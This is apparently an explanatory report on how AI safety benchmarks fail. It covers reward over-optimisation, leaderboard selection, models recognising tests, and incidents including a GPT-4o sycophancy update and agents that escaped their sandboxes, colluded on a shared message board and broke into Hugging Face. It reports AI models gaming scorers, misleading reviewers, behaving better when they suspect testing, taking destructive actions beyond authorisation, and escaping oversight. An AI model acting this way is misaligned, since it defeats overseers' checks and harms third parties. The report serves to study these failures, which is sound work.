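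Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, generally led to higher gold scores. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall after the peak, because with well-behaved noise the gold score should always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer replies tend to be better among ordinary replies, a proxy trained on them might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

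The gold model was itself a stand-in for human judges, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what those judges reward and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Later work showed that over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. It uses GPT-4's comparisons as the standard instead of a gold model, and finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of replies did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known shortcut may leave others in place.

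### When developers choose the best score

A developer can also optimise a score without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where users type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Arena measures what its users prefer and was not meant to measure alignment, but developers could select for a high safety score in the same way.

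Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests involving 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested several unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

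Reporting only the best score from several variants is a clear case of regressional Goodhart. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the best observed score will on average be about two standard errors above their true score. On an honesty benchmark with a standard error of 2 points, the company could report an improvement of about 4 points without having improved anything.

How much this matters on Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two estimates from simulation that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.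 *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could easily be noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

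LMArena's argument about fresh votes is convincing when a variant scored well by luck. It is less convincing when variants really differ, because one that wins more votes on Arena may not be better elsewhere. For example, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model that ranked second, while the standard version ranked 32nd. The experimental model wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and it dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for style. The Decoder cautions that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, so the ranks exaggerate the gap.

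Meta denied having trained on test sets, and LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. More votes wouldn't have corrected the ranking, because voters did prefer the experimental model's replies, but it was a mistake to treat that model's score as evidence about the standard model.

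Companies that take part in Arena also receive users' prompts, which they can train on. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on the knowledge test MMLU |
|---|---|---|
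| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The table supports this only in part, since nobody would expect practice at pleasing chat users to improve a model's knowledge. A second test of chat quality using prompts from elsewhere would have been more informative. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show that votes from real users would rise as much.

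Arena has since changed some of its rules. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several unreleased variants. The score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. These rules address scores that are high by chance and substitution of the kind seen with Llama 4, but they don't include Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to require companies to publish the scores of variants they withdraw.

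### When researchers train against safety benchmarks

A study from August 2026 gives some reason to hope that training against a safety benchmark doesn't always ruin it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 do the work of alignment researchers. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried to raise small models' scores on safety benchmarks for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking.

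Chen and colleagues say they included a benchmark only after extensive validation. For each failure, they gave the agents three to five benchmarks to optimise, which came from different sources and posed the problem in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguise harmful requests with a string of odd characters, a role-play or a rewording, so a defence against only one of these isn't enough. They also hid a further benchmark for each failure from the agents.

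Progress on each benchmark was measured as the gain from training divided by the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would have an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of about 19%.

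The agents had the names of the benchmarks but no access to the test items, and they couldn't train on benchmark data or on replies from stronger models. A monitor read their code before each training run of about 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark that no agent had optimised. If each method had been equally likely to raise or lower that score, all ten would have raised it about once in a thousand tries. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

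The automated auditor Petri provided a less similar test. The trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every type of failure and at almost every conversation length. This is the study's best evidence, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. Before the audits and the tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer fully independent in those later tests. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

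These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, whose curves also rise at first. Short training runs and several different benchmarks may have kept the models on the rising part of the curve. The improvements were also partial, with the agents closing 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs on sycophancy. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve actual harm, so such percentages don't translate directly into harm avoided.

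A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have overlooked the same tricks as the agents. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

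In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising Petri directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The result shows that an agent can quickly raise a Petri score, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would behave nearly as well as the released one in other situations.

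Chen and colleagues claim only that automating research on well-characterised failures may be practical in the near term. They describe their tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use and say they didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their method also can't address failures that have no benchmark yet.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

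Held-out tests are best at correcting for luck and memorisation. Luck on one set of items doesn't carry over to another, so retesting the winning model on new items gives a fair estimate of its score. But a held-out test doesn't reveal a flaw that both sets share. For example, a model that learned to dodge questions would do as well on MASK's 500 private items as on its 1,000 public ones.

Holding items back also reduces precision. A lie rate of 27% has a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points on 500 items, compared with 2.2 on all 1,500. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the items. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their procedure.

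Rotating the items makes memorisation less useful if the new items really are new. On Arena, where users write fresh prompts every day, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Rotation can also reduce extremal Goodhart in training if developers regularly collect new human judgments and train a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Going from four rounds to 16 therefore helps only as much as going from one to four. Rotation doesn't remove regressional Goodhart. People also have to write and check the new items, and scores from different editions are no longer directly comparable.

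Using several different kinds of measure protects against more of the mechanisms. Averaging their scores reduces noise. In the earlier example, a model scoring 4 on one test had an expected quality of 2. If 4 were its average across four tests with independent errors, its expected quality would be 3.2. Shortcuts also become harder to find, because a trick that works on one test may fail on the others. Four tests that share a judge or a definition of honesty protect much less, since their errors aren't independent. The developer has to pay to build, validate and run every test, and has to decide what to do when they disagree.

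Keeping a measure out of training preserves it as a check on causal Goodhart, because the model has had no chance to learn how to raise the score. But the developer then gives up what may be its best tool for fixing the fault, and it must also avoid using the measure to choose between models. Suppose a test catches 60% of faulty models. If a developer tries five equally faulty variants and the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass ($1 - 0.6^5$). A pass is then very weak evidence that the model is sound, even though no model was trained on the test.

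Singh and colleagues suggest limiting developers to about three private variants at a time and publishing every score. In this example, a limit of three in total would still leave a 78% chance that at least one faulty variant passes. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many variants had failed. But developers would lose some privacy when testing unfinished models, and some might stop submitting them.

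Adversarial Goodhart is the hardest to prevent, because the other party can adapt to each remedy. Outsiders can make cheating harder by controlling the test items, checking that the tested model is the one on sale and recording every attempt. That takes staff, access and the developer's cooperation. Even then, a model that has learned to recognise test items may recognise new and secret ones.

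## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Even if a benchmark's items cover the right situations, its judge scores them accurately, and no developer has trained on it, its score describes only how a model behaves in tests. If the model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests, the score will be too favourable, and adding more items of the same kind won't correct it.

Recognition biases a score only if it also changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $p_1$ when it takes a request for a test and at rate $p_0$ when it doesn't. If it takes a share $r$ of test items for tests, and a share $r'$ of real requests, then

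$$\text{real rate} - \text{test rate} = (r - r')(p_0 - p_1).$$

This assumes that the test items otherwise resemble real requests. The bias is zero if the model suspects it is being tested as often in real use as in tests, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. If suspicion makes the model behave worse, the test makes it look worse than it is in real use.

### Asking models to spot a test

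One way to estimate recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), an influential early study, did this with 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, because details such as folder names revealed which ones were tests.

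*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the chat part with 37 open-weight models. The best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. But a multiple-choice question looks like an exam whoever sends it, so the models may have recognised only the format. To check, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which some real requests were formatted like a benchmark and some test items were written casually. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at spotting tests dropped to about chance. A model that reacts only to format can still behave differently in a test, but the tester can fix that by rewording the items.

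A model's answer to the question also doesn't show whether it suspected a test during the original task, since the question itself may have prompted the suspicion. Some models may also say what the researcher seems to expect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic appeared better at detecting signs of a test.

### Counting remarks in the reasoning

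Developers more often have a second model search the first one's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This catches recognition during the task, but misses any that the model doesn't write down.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two methods on successive Claude models (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*). When testers asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers who counted only these remarks would have concluded that recognition had almost disappeared.

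The rates also vary widely between studies. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks less than 5% of the time in every condition. Kimi K2.6 was one of the exceptions. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that it scored 60% for evaluation awareness in research by Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore. A model's rate therefore depends on the tests and the definition used.

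Training also affects how often models remark on being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* follows an openly documented model through its training. These remarks were rare (about 1%) while the model was learning to predict text. They became more common when it trained on example replies, fell sharply when it trained on preferences, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. Training on material that resembles the tests may be another cause. According to the LessWrong post, one set of test scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios used in its training, and remarks on that set rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training.

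### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also look for recognition that doesn't appear in a model's replies, usually with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) did this for six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the probes distinguished MASK items from real WildChat messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to MASK items contained no sign of recognition. Across items, the correlation between the probe's score and such signs stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a probe with a random direction could achieve.

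This may be because the models recognise tests without saying so, or because the probes detect another difference between MASK items and ordinary chat, such as length or formatting. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether the model recognised each item as a test.

Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol was meant to show when the model had recognised a test, and they tried to predict it from the model's internal activity with ten probes and two newer kinds of tool. None predicted it reliably. The tools might do better on models that recognise tests without such training, but this was meant to be an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

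The symbol also shows that recognition can vary widely between tests. When the instructions didn't say whether the model was in a test, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on the knowledge test MMLU, but to only 5.0% on the harmful requests in the safety benchmark HarmBench and 14.8% on real WildChat messages. The model therefore flagged real messages as tests more often than it flagged HarmBench requests, which makes $r - r'$ negative in the formula. The training may have shaped this pattern, so it doesn't show how well other models recognise HarmBench.

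The LessWrong post reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, showed internal signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of turns in the behavioural audit, mostly without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the subject, gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts. Both figures can be right, because a transcript counts if even one turn shows these signs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model remarked on being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use.

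### The anti-scheming experiment

Training can make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn says that some of this training at least doubled the rate at which OpenAI's o3 showed recognition. The rate rose even though the researchers had removed training examples that mentioned evaluation. In a separate model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its capabilities, so anti-scheming training isn't the only cause.

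A lower rate of covert actions after this training could therefore mean that the models had become less inclined to act covertly or better at noticing when someone was checking. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested, and decreased when they added such remarks to reasoning that had none. Recognising the test, or at least writing about it, therefore accounted for part of the good behaviour.

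Recognising the test didn't account for all of the change in behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have had several motives at once, or may still have recognised the test without writing it down after the remarks were deleted. In the second case, the experiment would underestimate the effect of recognition. It might also overestimate the effect, because an inserted remark about a test may remind the model of its rules. Inserting a reminder of the rules that doesn't mention tests would show how much of the change comes from the reminder.

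### How much behaviour changes

Since then, researchers have used two main methods to change whether a model recognises a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with recognising tests. Nayan and colleagues used messages telling the model what kind of situation it was in.

| Change | Model | What was scored | Before | After |
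|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards recognition | Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Self-preservation | 56.7% | 39.9% |
| Steering in each direction | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Self-preservation | 33.2% | 22.4% and 27.0% |
| Message that a grader will assess the reply | 35 open models | Compliance with harmful requests | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| Message that the situation is real | 35 open models | Compliance with harmful requests | 18.0% | 12.2% |
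| Calling a task hypothetical instead of real | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outright refusals | 16.5% | 10.7% |

Steering Nemotron towards recognising the test lowered its score by about 17 points, but steering it away left the score nearly unchanged. Both results make sense if the model rarely recognised the test without steering. Words suggesting recognition appeared in only 0.8% of its reasoning, so there was little to suppress. If so, the original score is a fair estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the lower score shows what could happen if later models recognised the test more often.

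It isn't certain that recognition caused the drop, though. Steering raised the share of reasoning with such words only to 5.2%. Even if every additional case had turned a bad result into a good one, the score would have fallen by only 4.4 points. The rest of the drop must come from recognition that the model didn't write down or from some other effect of steering. Steering Qwen in opposite directions lowered the score both times, which suggests that side effects can matter. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out a likely mechanism. The steering direction may overlap with one that controls refusal, in which case steering would change both recognition and behaviour without recognition causing the change in behaviour.

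Steering has worked in a case where researchers knew how the model behaved in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in computer code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it write code in tests as it did in deployment. This is good evidence for the method, though type hints are far simpler than deception.

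The results from messages are harder to explain by recognition alone. Telling models that a grader would assess their reply made them comply with fewer harmful requests, as one would expect, but telling them that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more. Perhaps models become more careful whenever a message implies that their reply will have consequences. Calling a task hypothetical reduced refusals by 5.8 points, but mostly replaced them with ambiguous replies, and compliance barely changed (from 11.2% to 11.4%).

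Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. In an experiment by Xiong and colleagues (2025), described in the LessWrong post, rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary use reduced deception by about 25% on average. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such differences. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. Inserting a remark that framed the request in one of these ways usually moved compliance in the expected direction. A model's overall rate of recognising tests therefore can't predict whether its safety score is too high or too low.

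For the most capable models, the evidence comes mainly from their developers. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi's review of that model's system card, reports that inhibiting the model's recognition of tests led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary on longform.social, says that the same intervention increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic again describes the effects as modest in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

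### How much a good score is still worth

Hobbhahn thinks tests now provide a much weaker signal, though he says it's unclear how much weaker. If a model mentions a test in 20% of cases, he asks, how far can anyone trust the other 80%? The LessWrong post says that early versions of Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 underestimates the model's recognition of tests.

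In the formula's worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and never mistakes a real user for a tester. Its real rate of misbehaviour is then the test rate divided by $1 - r$, where $r$ is the share of tests it recognises. If it misbehaves in 1% of tests, the real rate is 1.25% when it recognises 20% of them, 1.8% when it recognises 45.5%, and 20% when it recognises 95%. Tests would therefore understate misbehaviour only slightly if the model recognised no more than a fifth of them. The serious danger is that the true share is close to 100% and the model rarely mentions it. It would also be serious if a model recognised mainly the tests of its worst behaviour, because its results on the other tests would be weak evidence about that behaviour.

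By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing remarks about tests in the written reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic's effects were also modest. This evidence is more convincing for models that seldom recognise tests internally than for models that recognise them without saying so, because a model may still recognise a test after its written reasoning is edited.

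More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the tools and instructions of Claude Code in detail and had simulated users give the agent ordinary tasks. When models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, models could still distinguish the tests from real use. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of these scenarios when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never raised it, but the testers couldn't see its reasoning.

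Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. They also argue that if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, it may do so in real use too, which would make $r'$ nearly equal to $r$ and the bias small. This would hold only if real use gave the model no better reason to believe the task was real.

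Developers can also build tests from real conversations. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI did this with user data stripped of identifying details, and models could barely tell the tests from actual use. Such tests are well suited to detecting failures that occur in everyday conversations. They are less useful for detecting sabotage or attempts to escape control, because ordinary users seldom give models the opportunity. They may also stop working if developers train models on them.

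Better steering experiments would help to settle how much recognition matters. Researchers would need to steer capable models in tests for serious misbehaviour, and compare the results with those from equally strong steering in random directions. Nayan and colleagues included that control in small Gemma models, and found that steering along the recognition direction changed results on three tasks while random steering did not. If misbehaviour increased greatly under recognition steering but not under random steering, that would support Hobbhahn's view. A small increase would support the other side only with good evidence that steering had removed the recognition itself, and not just the model's remarks about being tested.

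Comparing test scores with real use would be more direct. If recognising tests makes good scores nearly uninformative, models should fail more often in real use than in tests, especially where recognition is most common. If recognition barely distorts scores, the two failure rates should be roughly equal even for the models and tasks with the most recognition. A developer could check this for sycophancy by having the same judge score test conversations and a random sample of real ones. Matching rates would be much less reassuring for sabotage, because some real cases would go unnoticed.

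## Cases in which scores and behaviour came apart

Most comparisons between test results and real behaviour involving serious misbehaviour come from incidents in which a model did something harmful after its developer or an outside tester had reported reassuring results. There are at least five possible explanations for such a mismatch, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What would help |
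|---|---|---|
| The behaviour was not covered | Nobody tested for it | A new test |
| The scaffolding differed | Testers used other prompts, tools or safeguards | Testing the complete system |
| The score had been optimised | Training or selection raised the score but not the quality behind it | A measure kept out of training |
| The model recognised the test | It behaved differently because it expected grading | More realistic tests, or checks in real use |
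| The threshold was wrong | The result was accurate, but people accepted too much risk | A stricter rule for acting on the result |

If nobody tested for the behaviour, the incident reveals a gap in coverage. It doesn't show that any score was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

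OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The update generally did well on fixed tests of skills, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

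None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, and its researchers were studying related problems, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. For the fixed tests, this is a gap in coverage rather than a wrong score.

The A/B tests, by contrast, were sensitive to flattery but rewarded it. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all three. More votes wouldn't have corrected this, just as they wouldn't have corrected Llama 4's ranking on Arena.

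OpenAI had also begun using the votes as a reward signal in training. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because the model was trained on the votes, they were no longer an independent check on its behaviour, and optimising the score explains part of the failure.

In hindsight, it looks like OpenAI should have trusted the testers' unease. How much weight it deserved depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI doesn't report. If such doubts are common, blocking a release whenever they arise would stop many good updates. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

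### Assurances about GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

METR published its assessment of Sol on 26 June. The assessment mainly tested capability, but METR also considered what Sol's misbehaviour implied about alignment. Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways, and OpenAI had found incidents itself and told METR about them. METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of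 models in internal use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated Sol's hacking ability as High, below the top level, Critical. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found software flaws and produced parts of attacks, but it couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. In outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small networks with weak security, but warned that its simulations were simpler than real company networks.

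OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though it added that the absolute rates of such behaviour "remain low". In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it ran destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI grades misaligned actions in internal coding work from 0 to 4, and it had not observed Sol acting at level 4, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

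### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Instead, agents set up a shared message board and got access to the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

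The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had quickly found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

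OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives many of the earlier events, which look quite different beside the published assurances.

| Date in 2026 | What people published or decided | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and internet access | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training |
| 26 June | METR published its assessment of Sol | Gained administrator access to a software service shared by the sandboxes |
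| 27 June | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue | Continued to use the service as a message board |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests | Lost the first message board |
| 8–9 July | OpenAI published the system card | Set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | | Broke into Hugging Face |
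| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI responded to an alert, traced the break-in to its agents and disclosed this | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

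### Which explanations fit the break-in

The system card covers only the GPT-5.6 family and does not rate the internal model that drove the attack, so for that model the case shows a gap in coverage. System cards help people decide how to treat a released model, but this unreleased model harmed another company while OpenAI was still studying it.

Sol's own rating is harder to judge. In its technical report, OpenAI says one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing an attack that had already been worked out. The agent then tried and failed to gain wider access. This fits the card's claim that Sol couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. But OpenAI concludes that agents working together can successfully attack such targets. The card's tests didn't measure what Sol could do when hundreds of other agents, many running on a more persistent model, shared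 their discoveries with it.

The scaffolding also differed from the one customers use. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with only light instructions and, to measure the models' full ability, without the usual safety filters. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task, and found that the rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the prompt and software used in OpenAI's products. If that holds up, the effect is far larger than the average changes Gringras found on safety benchmarks. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it designed the test after it knew what had happened in the incident. The result supports a claim that the product is safer than the bare model, but it gives little reassurance about internal research, where the bare model was running.

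METR's reassurance about monitoring failed for a related reason. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so METR may be right that such misbehaviour is easy to detect where the monitors are running. OpenAI's estimate could be optimistic, though, because it improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned about the incident.

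On 27 June, staff had an accurate warning without needing a monitor and had linked it to the right test, but they wrongly judged that it didn't justify stopping the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The reported rates of misbehaviour raise another threshold problem. Suppose that an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board. That sounds low, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With 30,000 of them, the chance that at least one does it is

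$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 95\%.$$

The other agents' behaviour then changes too. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some refused, and one reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical". A rate measured on agents working separately can't include this influence, so even an accurate rate may poorly predict what a large group will do.

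The agents knew they were in a test and thought constantly about its scorer, which made their behaviour worse. This helps to explain the attack, but not why the earlier results were reassuring. OpenAI's system card reports that Sol reasoned about grading more than GPT-5.5 did on a set of alignment tests, but almost never did so in simulations of ordinary use. The simulations may therefore be a good guide to how Sol treats customers, but not to how it behaves when it is trying to pass a test.

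Optimising for the training reward contributed to the problem. The reward was meant to represent doing the task well, but some of the training instead reinforced breaking out of the task's limits. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had sometimes earned high rewards by cheating. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original and copied it. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

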